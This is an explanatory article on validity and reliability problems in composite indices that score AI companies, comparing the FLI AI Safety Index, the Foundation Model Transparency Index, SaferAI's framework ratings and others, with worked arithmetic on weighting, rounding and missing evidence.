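# Validity problems in composite indices for scoring AI systems and their outputs

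## What a composite index is and how AI companies, models and outputs are scored

A composite index combines the scores of several components into a single score. Statisticians have long built such indices to compare countries on properties that no single statistic measures, such as competitiveness or sustainability, and since 2023 research groups have built them for companies that develop AI. The smallest components, called indicators, are individually scored items, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy. Most indices group their indicators into domains, each with its own sub-score.

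A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. In July 2026, FLI gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a score of 2.66, or C+, the highest among nine companies. The scale follows American school grades, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

### How Anthropic came to score 2.66

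FLI's staff began with 37 indicators in six domains. For each indicator, they gathered what they could find about every company up to 3 June 2026: technical reports, policies, results on outside safety benchmarks, investigative journalism, and answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies, including Anthropic, returned. They arranged this evidence in grading sheets and sent them to seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager.

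Each reviewer took the domains closest to their own expertise and gave every company one letter grade per domain. FLI fixed no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base the grade for "current harms" on benchmark results while another looked mainly at lawsuits and incidents. FLI then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get the total.

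Anthropic's six letter grades were C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and accountability, and B+ for information sharing. Converted back into numbers, these average 2.55, which is 0.11 below the published score, probably because of rounding. FLI seems to round down to the nearest letter, since xAI's 0.65 earned an F although a D- begins at 0.7. If FLI rounds domain grades the same way, each letter omits a few hundredths or tenths of a point that the published total still includes. Consistent with this, the published total exceeds the average of the letters for all nine companies.

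The convention matters more than it may seem, because 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). Had FLI rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have had a B-, and the finding that no company did better than C+ would have disappeared. OpenAI lost its own C+ by a similar margin. It had 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and 2.28 in the new one, just under the line. (The tables of the 2026 edition print a C for OpenAI; the running text still has a C+ next to the 2.28.)

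FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. An outsider can trace the 2.66 back to six letter grades and read the evidence the reviewers saw, but cannot see how the seven reviewers got from that evidence to the grades.

### The general formula

The standard reference on the subject is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote together with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. ("Composite indicator" is the handbook's term for a composite index.) In its notation $x_{q,c}$ is the raw value of indicator $q$ for case $c$, where the case may be a country or a company. Normalisation, the conversion of indicators with different units to a common scale, turns $x_{q,c}$ into $I_{q,c}$. A weight $w_q$ is the multiplier that the index gives to that component. In the simplest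 and most common design the index is a weighted sum:

$$CI_c=\sum_{q=1}^{Q} w_q\,I_{q,c}, \qquad \sum_{q=1}^{Q} w_q = 1$$

Suppose an index has three components. Company A runs 12 of 20 recommended safety tests. It reports incidents after 15 days, which is scored on a scale from full marks for same-day reporting to zero for 30 days. Its whistleblowing policy is rated 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Component | Raw value | Normalised value | Weight | Contribution |
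|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Incident reporting | 15 days | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Whistleblowing policy | 4 on a 1–5 scale | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| **Total** | | | **1.0** | **0.60** |

Company B runs all 20 tests (1.00), takes the full 30 days to report an incident (0.00) and has a middling policy, rated 3 (0.50). Its weighted total is 0.50 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.60, so both companies score 60 out of 100, though anyone worried about slow incident reporting would much prefer A. When a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another, this is called compensation. The tie also depends on the weights. With equal weights, A would lead by about 62 to 50.

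FLI's index fits the formula only at the top level, where each domain score is an $I$ and every $w$ is one sixth. Below that, a reviewer's judgement replaces both the normalisation and the weights, and no written rule could reproduce that judgement.

### Constructs, validity and reliability

An index's construct is the property its makers want to measure. Safety and transparency are constructs that people can observe only through their signs. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring of the same case gives the same result.

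A score can be reliable without being valid. Two clerks who count the pages of a company's safety policy will get the same number, but the page count is a poor guide to safety. It is harder to imagine a score that is valid without being reliable. If a company's grade changes with the choice of reviewer, part of the grade reflects the reviewer and is not evidence about the company.

A score can also be valid for one interpretation but not for another. FLI's results may be decent evidence that Anthropic documents its safety practices more fully than Mistral, the French developer that came last with 0.33. They are much weaker evidence that Claude is less likely to hurt someone than Mistral's models. FLI acknowledges in its methodology that it cannot independently verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

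What readers can learn from an index depends on how it presents its results. A ranking gives only an order, so one entry always comes first, even if every entry is poor. A rating places each entry on a scale with fixed standards, so all nine companies could fail. A dashboard shows the component scores side by side and leaves readers to combine them.

FLI publishes all of these, and they do not always agree. Its ranking places the Chinese developer Z.ai (0.88) one place above Alibaba Cloud (0.87), while its rating gives both a D-. But in the dashboard of domain letters, Alibaba Cloud matches Z.ai in five domains and beats it in the sixth, governance, with a D- to Z.ai's F. Z.ai must have come out ahead on differences in the numerical domain scores that are too small to change the letters. The overall gap of 0.01 is also too small to justify trusting either order.

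### The handbook's ten steps

The OECD handbook's authors wrote for people who compare countries, but hardly anything in their procedure depends on that. They recommend ten steps in what they call an ideal sequence:

1. **Theoretical framework:** define the property, its parts and the criteria for choosing indicators.
2. **Data selection:** choose indicators for their soundness, measurability, coverage and relevance.
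3. **Missing data:** estimate missing values where needed, and report how uncertain the estimates are.
4. **Multivariate analysis:** examine how the indicators correlate, and whether the pattern fits the framework.
5. **Normalisation:** put the indicators on a common scale and deal with extreme values.
6. **Weighting and aggregation:** choose weights and a formula, and decide how much compensation to allow.
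7. **Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis:** recompute the index under other defensible choices.
8. **Return to the data:** find out which indicators drive a good or bad result.
9. **Links to other variables:** compare the index with other measures.
10. **Presentation:** choose displays that inform the audience and do not distort the result.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* puts the framework first because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". According to the handbook, the framework should be based on what is desirable to measure, not on which indicators are available, and state-of-the-art statistics will not rescue an index with a weak theory or soft data. This advice is hard to follow when scoring AI companies. FLI designed its indicators around what companies disclose, and it leaves out spending on protecting model weights (the files that contain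 a trained model) because companies rarely publish it.

The handbook gives arguments both for and against building composite indices. A composite can summarise a complex subject for decision-makers, is easier to read than a long list of indicators, and can track progress over time. It also draws public attention, which promotes accountability. However, a badly built or misinterpreted composite sends misleading policy messages and invites simplistic conclusions. If its construction is opaque, people can use it to justify a policy they already wanted, and the total can hide serious failings in one dimension. Policymakers may also neglect whatever is hard to measure, and the choice of indicators and weights can become a political dispute.

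Several of these benefits and dangers come from the same feature of a composite index. The 2.66 is quicker to grasp than six letter grades because it doesn't show the individual grades, such as the D+ for existential safety, FLI's name for preparedness against extreme risks from future AI systems. A reader who cares mostly about those risks can't see the grade they need from the 2.66 alone.

The handbook also describes a disagreement between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators hold that a single summary figure can capture something real and that the media, and through them policymakers, pay attention to little else. Non-aggregators would stop once they had a good set of indicators, because they regard the weights as arbitrary. The handbook does not try to settle the disagreement. It compares a composite to a mathematical model, whose construction depends more on the modeller's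 skill than on universal rules, and says that a composite is justified by its fitness for the intended purpose and its acceptance by peers. An index is hard to justify this way if its makers have several purposes in mind or have never clearly stated one, because nobody can then judge its fitness.

### Four indices of AI companies and countries

Current AI indices, including FLI's, differ a good deal in what they score and how. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (FMTI; Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much developers disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, is narrower. It assesses the policies in which companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks within bounds.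 The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (GIRAI; Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores countries and is closest to the tradition that the OECD handbook grew out of.

| Index | Cases | Components | Who scores, and how | How the makers combine the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, summer 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | 9 companies | 37 indicators in 6 domains | 7 outside reviewers give one letter per domain | Mean of reviewers, then mean of domains; no fixed indicator weights |
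| FMTI 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | 13 companies | 100 indicators in 3 domains | The research team decides yes or no | One point per indicator |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | 12 companies | 65 criteria in 4 dimensions | Two researchers give percentages, two more review them | Weighted criteria, equally weighted dimensions |
| GIRAI 2026 (Adeleke and colleagues) | 135 countries | 38 indicators; 37 of them in 5 dimensions | Local researchers code evidence, and reviewers check it; outside datasets supply the rest | Equally weighted dimensions, then a penalty |

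The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, and in early December 2026 it still listed the summer edition as its latest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2.01) score well above the other companies. Meta follows with 1.32, and the remaining five all score below 1.

The FMTI is the simplest of the four to compute. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and the developer's policies after release. Each satisfactory disclosure earns one point, so a disclosure about water consumption adds as much as one about protection for whistleblowers. For the most recent edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit transparency reports and compiled the information themselves for six that did not. The mean score was about 41 out of 100.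 IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

A high score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) means that a company discloses a lot to the public. A company could score well while fully disclosing that it does very little for safety, so the FMTI would be seriously flawed as a safety index, though this isn't a flaw in a transparency index.

SaferAI's construct is narrower still, covering only what a company commits to in its framework document. Stelling and colleagues drew their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each company one of seven scores between 0 and 100% on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and a company that copied the best existing provision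 on every criterion would still get only 54%.

An outsider can redo much of the arithmetic here. Anthropic's dimension scores are 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average 34%, and the published material includes quotations and reasons for all 780 pairs of company and criterion. This openness makes the result easier to contest, but the 34% applies to a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to FLI.

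GIRAI, now in its second edition, arranges its indicators in a grid of five dimensions by three pillars. The dimensions range from inclusion and diversity to the use of AI in public services. The pillars are government policy, civil society engagement, and enabling conditions such as the rule of law. For the first two pillars, a network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators assessed 376 policy frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 civil society initiatives, covering November 2023 to September 2025. The third pillar uses existing international datasets. The 38th indicator is outside the grid and records whether a government has deployed AI systems with unacceptable risks, such as social scoring. Deploying them lowers the country's final score directly, so the effect is not diluted by the other indicators as it would be in a plain weighted sum.

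Unlike these four indices, the tracker described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) scores AI models themselves. It compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. A trust score is narrower still and rates a single generated text.

Companies already disagree about which unit to score. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts, since businesses that use its open-weight models can add the safety controls their own setting requires. The objection has some force if the score is read as a forecast of harm in use, but less if it rates the company's own conduct, because Mistral could publish a safety framework whatever its customers do.

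### Who uses the scores

Most people learn about these indices from the news. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Digital Journal, presented FLI's grades as a "safety ranking" with Anthropic at the top. Axios gave more context, noting that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. A grade needs only modest validity to be used in a news story, as long as readers learn what it covers.

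eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treated the results as a question of supplier governance and rightly warned that the scores "are not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production". Business buyers need more than these scores because they deploy a particular model in a particular setting, and FLI's reviewers graded neither. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, cites the FMTI as evidence of poor documentation, which shifts the burden of judging risk from the supplier to the public body. However, *MÖVE* compares models using a separate checklist, built from the documentation duties in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

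Stelling and colleagues suggest that assessments like theirs could also help investors judge their exposure to AI-related risks. For this purpose, a score would have to predict outcomes such as fines, lawsuits or accidents, and a careful reading of a policy document does not establish that the score predicts them.

Other researchers reuse the scores as data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, states that the transparency of foundation models declined in 2025, and the average FMTI score fell from 58 to 41. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, explains that its makers changed the indicators that year and made several harder to satisfy. Some of the 17-point drop may therefore reflect the stricter indicators.

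The companies also read their grades. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", though he is not a neutral source.

Lawmakers have perhaps made the most consequential use of any of these scores. Wan and colleagues report that the first FMTI, from 2023, informed the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. A legislator deciding which disclosures to require can learn a great deal from the separate indicators, for instance that companies are especially secretive about training data and computing power. The average of 41 contributes almost nothing to that decision, so the non-aggregators are right on this point.

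## Choosing what to measure and what counts as evidence

After choosing a construct, an index maker has to decide which indicators will represent it and what evidence will earn credit on each. The right choice depends on how the indicators relate to the construct. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, distinguish two kinds of relationship.

### Reflective and formative measurement

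In reflective measurement, the construct causes the indicators. Depression makes people sleep badly, lose their appetite and drop their hobbies, so a questionnaire about these symptoms measures its effects. In formative measurement, the indicators make up the construct. Researchers commonly build socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation. Losing a well-paid job lowers a person's status, but the drop in status doesn't cause the job loss.

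If $\eta$ is the construct and $x_q$ an indicator, the reflective model is

$$x_q=\lambda_q\,\eta+\varepsilon_q$$

where the loading $\lambda_q$ is the strength of the construct's effect on the indicator, and $\varepsilon_q$ is everything else that affects it. Suppose that the $\varepsilon$ terms are unrelated to each other and to $\eta$, and that all the indicators and the construct have a variance of 1. Then the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings, so indicators with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. An indicator that correlates with none of the others probably measures something else.

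The formative model runs the other way:

$$\eta=\sum_q w_q\,x_q$$

Under this equation, the items need not be correlated. Income and education would both belong to socioeconomic status even in a society where they were unrelated, so correlation can't show whether an item belongs. Removing income would also turn socioeconomic status into a different construct, whereas a depression questionnaire with nine questions instead of ten still measures depression, only a little less reliably. Choosing the items of a formative index is therefore a value judgement about what the construct should include, and the makers have to defend it with arguments.

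The FMTI is formative because Wan and colleagues define transparency through 100 disclosures, and their definition doesn't imply that a company that reports its water use will also report its biggest government contracts. They drew on recent research and had their advisory board and outside AI researchers review the list. A formative index needs this kind of evidence, ideally with an account of who needs each disclosure and why. However, they also conclude from the wide spread of scores that transparency practices mostly reflect how much a company prioritizes transparency. This is a reflective reading because it treats the company's priorities as the common cause of its disclosures. To support it, they would have to show that the indicators correlate as they would if they shared this cause, and that a rival cause, such as the size of the documentation team, doesn't explain the pattern equally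 well.

SaferAI's index is formative too. Stelling and colleagues derived their criteria from an earlier proposal for managing AI risk, so they need evidence that this proposal describes good risk management. Their scoring rules fit the formative reading because a company can get full marks on some criteria by either of two routes, such as evaluating its models rigorously itself or having third parties do so. Under a reflective model, companies serious about evaluation would tend to do both.

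Their results also show why the distinction between reflective and formative models matters. Across the twelve companies, the published scores for risk identification and risk analysis correlate at 0.91, while those for risk analysis and governance correlate at only 0.37 (a rough figure with so few companies). A psychometrician using a reflective model might conclude that governance doesn't belong in the index. In a formative index, the low correlation isn't a problem, and it even means that the governance scores add information that the others lack.

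The Future of Life Institute's index mixes formative and reflective measurement. Its total is formative, since no single cause is likely to explain watermarking, military contracts and bug bounties. But four of the nine indicators in the "current harms" domain are external safety benchmarks, which are naturally read as reflective. If models differ in a general tendency to behave safely, their results on the four benchmarks should rise and fall together, and a benchmark that did not follow this pattern would be suspect. The other five indicators need an argument for their inclusion.

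Even where correlation is a fair test, it is not sufficient. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out that indicators can agree for a bad reason, such as a bias shared by the institutions behind them or a common measuring convention. Four safety benchmarks could agree, for example, because all of them reward a model for refusing requests. The paper is mainly about AI systems that judge individuals, such as job applicants, but it briefly discusses composite indices. It argues that the choice and weighting of components define what the index represents, so "statistical fit cannot settle the normative definition". If an analyst found that military use correlates with nothing else in FLI's index, that would not show that military use is irrelevant to safety, which would need a separate argument. FLI does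 at least publish a reason for most of its indicators under the heading "why it matters", so critics can dispute those choices one at a time.

### Missing content and contamination

A set of indicators has missing content if it leaves out part of the construct it is meant to measure, as an algebra exam without equations would. It is contaminated if its scores also depend on something outside the construct, as when a mathematics exam is so wordy that slow readers fail it.

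The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) domain for current harms omits some of the harms it is meant to cover, and one of FLI's reviewers called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". FLI lists what benchmarks fail to capture, including AI-associated psychosis, the erosion of users' independent thinking, effects on education and environmental costs. The 2026 edition partly fills the gap with two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, but FLI still expects the domain to understate the extent of harm. Such omissions distort a ranking when companies differ on what is left out. For example, a company whose chatbot has many emotionally dependent users could look as harmless as one whose model mostly writes code.

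In the same index, the indicator on the G7 Hiroshima Process is likely contaminated. The Process is a voluntary scheme through which AI developers publish answers to a questionnaire about safety and governance, and six of the nine companies have not taken part. FLI notes that three of the six, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, are not based in a G7 country. To the extent that this explains their absence, the indicator measures where a company has its headquarters. FLI lets each reviewer decide how much to discount the indicator.

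Both problems are common in benchmarks, which matters for any index that uses benchmark results. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for large language models. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 with suitable keywords in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then made the final selection by hand and answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. Two experts independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

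Of the papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions, or about 37% of all papers, concerned a concept that researchers define in conflicting ways or have not clearly defined. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks for this problem and give "harmlessness" as an example. Just over half the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

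Several of the findings are examples of the two problems above. In 12.3% of the papers, the test items came only from readily available data, so relevant content may be missing. Bean and colleagues mention a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its organisers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it copes with larger numbers. And 21.1% of benchmarks require a particular output format, which contaminates the score if a model reasons correctly but gets the format wrong. Bean and colleagues advise measuring only the phenomenon, for example by testing formatting skill separately or letting the model try again. They also recommend measuring the parts of a composite phenomenon separately, though they accept that combining measures can be useful when no single one is adequate.

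These figures describe the field as a whole, and FLI's four benchmarks may be better than average. But a benchmark's flaws carry over into any index that uses it, and averaging the benchmark with eight other indicators only makes those flaws harder to see.

### FLI's own survey and open letter as indicators

Two of the ten indicators in FLI's information-sharing domain concern the index maker itself. One records whether a company returned FLI's survey. The other records whether it has endorsed an open letter of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely, and strong public support. (Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.)

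The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the letter, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on the day of the launch and FLI's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), confirms. In its grading sheet, FLI describes the letter as endorsed by a broad coalition and does not mention who organised it. The announcement also lists Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers who grade the companies, among the signatories.

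There is a reasonable case for counting whether a company answers the survey. FLI publishes the answers in full, so a company that responds shares information, often on matters about which companies otherwise publish little. Answering can also hurt a company, as when OpenAI's response revealed that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. But FLI already uses the answers as evidence for other indicators, so a company that responds may gain twice, while one that published the same facts on its own website would gain only once.

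FLI counts endorsement of the letter because it publicly commits a company to restraint, especially when it comes from the leadership. A company's position is relevant to anyone who thinks restraint over superintelligence is essential to safety. But if the domain measures openness, the indicator is contamination, because a company can be completely open about opposing a prohibition. FLI could answer that the domain's full title is "Information Sharing and Public Messaging", and that it also covers whether a company's messaging fits responsible AI governance. But FLI would then be using its own campaign to define "responsible". It is also unclear what can be inferred about the companies from the signatures. Z.ai's chief executive signed, while FLI found six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but nobody from the leadership of those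 three companies.

The two indicators carry little weight overall, though perhaps enough to change a rank. If all ten indicators counted equally, moving from an F to an A+ on both would add 0.14 points to the total score. Z.ai, which returned the survey and whose chief executive signed, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. Both got a D in this domain, so if FLI rounds down, their domain scores differ by less than 0.3 and the effect on the total is less than 0.05. That limit is still several times the gap between them. Nobody outside FLI can find out whether the two indicators decided the order, because the reviewers chose their own weights and gave one letter for the whole domain. For the same reason, readers who reject either indicator cannot remove it and recompute the score.

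On balance, the survey is a good source of evidence but a weak indicator. The letter would be easier to defend in a separate domain on policy positions, with FLI's role stated next to it.

SaferAI has a milder version of this problem. Stelling and colleagues disclose that it helped the Emirati company G42 write its safety framework, and that G42 then came third out of twelve with 24%. A company that takes advice from the people who wrote a checklist will tend to do well on it, even without any favouritism.

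### The EleutherAI critique of the FMTI

The open-source research group EleutherAI argued that the first FMTI measures the wrong construct. In a critique from October 2023, the month the index came out, Nathan Lambert and three co-authors wrote that it measures "how well-documented a commercial product is". Their main example was BLOOM-Z, an open language model from the research collaboration BigScience. They acknowledge having a stake in it, since each of them had worked on the project or belonged to an institution that had.

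EleutherAI's central objection is that the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) treats a model and a hosted service as the same thing. Researchers make a model once, describe it in a paper and release it under a licence, whereas a company runs a hosted service continuously for customers who accept its terms. EleutherAI counts more than ten of the 100 indicators that make no sense for a model like BLOOM-Z. One required the number of people affected by the model, which nobody can know when anyone may download it, and monitoring users to find out would violate their trust. BLOOM-Z also lost points for having no policy on permitted users, although its licence covers this.

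EleutherAI also found mistakes in how the scorers handled evidence. They marked BLOOM-Z as not reporting who owned its computing hardware, for instance, when the information was in the paper linked at the top of its documentation. With its corrections, EleutherAI gave BLOOM-Z 85%, in a year when the highest official score was 54. (The earlier version of the critique, Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, had 87%.)

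EleutherAI sees the opposite error in GPT-4's score of 48%. The model earned half the points for methods and basic model facts, though OpenAI had revealed nothing substantial about how it built the model. The FMTI replied, as EleutherAI quotes it, that developers who release their model weights score on six indicators. EleutherAI found that GPT-4 had scored on five of the six, although its weights had not been released. On indicators about user data, the FMTI replied that a developer could earn the points by stating that it does not store or sell such data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for failing to deny something that obviously didn't apply to them.

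"The Foundation Model Transparency Index" warns that transparency is not the same as responsibility, that companies can game it or use it to deflect scrutiny, and that it can conflict with privacy. EleutherAI quotes these warnings and complains that the paper goes on to ignore them. The complaint is fair about gaming, which depends partly on which items an index rewards. It is less fair about responsibility, because no choice of indicators could make transparency equal to responsibility, and the paper could only warn readers of the difference.

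How damaging the critique is depends on the construct the index is meant to measure. If the construct is how much a model's disclosures help a researcher reproduce it, GPT-4's score of 48% is absurd. If it is what a company tells its customers and the public about a commercial model, most of the disputed indicators belong in the index, and the mistake was to apply them to BLOOM-Z. Because the index is formative, no statistical test can decide between these two constructs, so the authors had to choose one and state their choice.

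Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index as a measure of the transparency of AI companies, and all 13 organisations they scored are companies. They also rewrote the indicators, citing recent research, changes in the industry and lessons from earlier editions. Releasing model weights now has its own indicator, and three others cover whether outsiders can reproduce a company's evaluations of capabilities, risks and safeguards. The earlier indicators on limitations and trustworthiness, which EleutherAI had criticised as repetitive or lacking agreed standards, are now part of a single group on risks.

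In other respects the index has moved further from what EleutherAI wanted. It has added indicators for disclosing a model's largest business customers and government contracts, and the split between consumer and business use. It still includes an indicator on detecting machine-generated content, which EleutherAI had called deeply problematic because no reliable method existed for text. Releasing the weights still earns only one point out of 100.

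The 2025 results partly support each side. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, as one would expect if the index rewards product documentation. But among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81 while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. A company can evidently release its weights and keep most other information secret, which is a good reason for a transparency index to cover more than weights.

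### Disclosure and practice

Even a well-chosen indicator usually records what a company has said, while many readers want to know what it does. Mukundan and colleagues describe a similar problem in epidemiology, where the number of reported cases depends on both how many people are infected and what share of infections doctors detect. The same count can therefore come from very different epidemics. Likewise, a company that follows 80% of recommended safety practices and discloses half of them looks the same as a company that follows 40% and discloses them all. Telling the two apart requires another kind of evidence, such as an audit, because more disclosures of the same kind will not help.

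SaferAI's scores are open to this problem by design. Stelling and colleagues assess whether commitments are present, detailed and firmly worded, but not whether they are good. A company could earn credit for defining danger thresholds that are far too high, or for promising outside audits and then hiring an incompetent auditor. A criterion that a framework addresses with limited information gets 25% and one with substantial detail gets 75%, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Some descriptions on the scale also refer to implementation that "appears thorough", which is hard to judge from a policy document alone.

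They take the frameworks at face value and give an example of what can go wrong. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber evaluations. The final version, published a month after the model's release, omitted the thresholds. Conversely, a company with strong internal practices but a thin framework will score too low.

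SaferAI could have reduced this second error by counting other documents, as it did in its first ratings in 2024. Stelling and colleagues decided against it to avoid favouring larger companies, since companies differ greatly in how much they publish. This made their comparison fairer but left it with less evidence. California's SB 53 may narrow the gap between what companies promise and what they do, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. It remains unclear what counts as a violation.

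The Future of Life Institute draws on a wider range of evidence, including journalism and benchmark results, but concedes that it can hardly distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice. The problem is worse because much of the evidence in its grading sheets consists of stated commitments. The institute itself reports that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from what the companies do, and concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

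FLI's best remedy is to pair an indicator of a company's policy with an indicator of its conduct. In the governance domain, reviewers see an analysis of each company's whistleblowing policy alongside evidence of how the company has treated people who spoke out. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but Meta was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which FLI says undermined the score.

Disclosure can even follow from bad practice. xAI publishes the system prompts that guide its Grok chatbots, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not. But xAI began doing so after two unauthorised changes to the prompt, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements. xAI should get credit for publishing the prompts in an index of transparency, but an index of safety has to weigh that disclosure against the incidents that prompted it.

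The question is slightly different for the FMTI, because disclosure is what the index is meant to measure. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the research team gathered. The three companies in the top group all wrote their own reports, while the team compiled the information for the three in the bottom group. Wan and colleagues take this to show that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in.

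At least three explanations are possible, and only the third is a measurement error. Open companies may be more willing to write reports. Writing a report may also make a company more transparent, as in 2024, when companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Or the researchers may miss information that a company's own staff would have found, as EleutherAI says happened with BLOOM-Z. In 2025 the team used AI agents to help with the search and manually checked everything the agents retrieved, which does more to prevent false finds than missed information. Anthropic is a partial counterexample to all three explanations, because it submitted no report yet satisfied nearly every indicator that OpenAI did, and some that OpenAI did not.

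### Scoring missing evidence

When researchers find no evidence on an indicator, they score it zero in most indices. This is usually right for the FMTI, because it measures transparency, and information that nobody can find adds little to that. In a safety index, scoring zero means assuming that a company that says nothing about a practice does not follow it. Index makers may defend this by placing the burden of proof on companies, but they should then say that the score is a lower limit.

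Scoring an indicator as zero is wrong when the indicator does not apply. Suppose 10 of 100 indicators do not apply to a research project, which satisfies 60 of the other 90. Counting the ten as failures gives the project 60%, while leaving them out gives it 67%. BLOOM-Z's developers had a legitimate complaint on this point, even if one accepts the rest of the FMTI's design.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has no fixed rule for missing information and lets its reviewers decide how to treat it. In some cases, FLI describes the legal requirements instead. Its incident reporting entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud contain the same description of Chinese regulations and nothing about what each company does. This prevents an automatic zero, but it assumes that the companies comply and cannot reveal any difference between them. FLI itself notes that their ratings largely reflect the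 Chinese regulatory environment.

The AI Pluralism Index is more explicit about what it does not know. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, a different work from the benchmark review with nearly the same title, scores how far the people affected by AI can shape its goals, data, safeguards and use. The index has four equally weighted pillars: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Indicators run from 0 to 1, and coverage $C$ is the share of indicators with evidence. For each pillar Mushkani defines a known-only score $S^{\text{known}}$, which is the average over the indicators with evidence, along with two limits. The evidence score counts every unknown as 0, and the optimistic score counts every unknown as 1. It follows that

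$$S^{\text{evid}}=C\,S^{\text{known}},\qquad S^{\text{opt}}=C\,S^{\text{known}}+(1-C)$$

Two invented companies show how much depends on the choice:

| | Secretive company | Open company |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators with evidence | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Known-only score | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Evidence score (unknown = 0) | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Optimistic score (unknown = 1) | 0.97 | 0.64 |

The secretive company comes out ahead on the known-only score but far behind on the evidence score. Using the known-only score means assuming that the hidden indicators resemble the visible ones, which is doubtful because companies have a strong incentive to publish favorable results. Coverage shows how much the score depends on that assumption.

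In Mushkani's pilot, the median coverage across all the organisations was only about 18%. OpenAI had the highest known-only score, 0.32, with coverage of about 40%, followed by Anthropic with 0.20 and about 28%. If coverage is roughly equal across the four pillars, OpenAI's true score could lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap almost completely, so we cannot tell from the pilot which company is more pluralistic.

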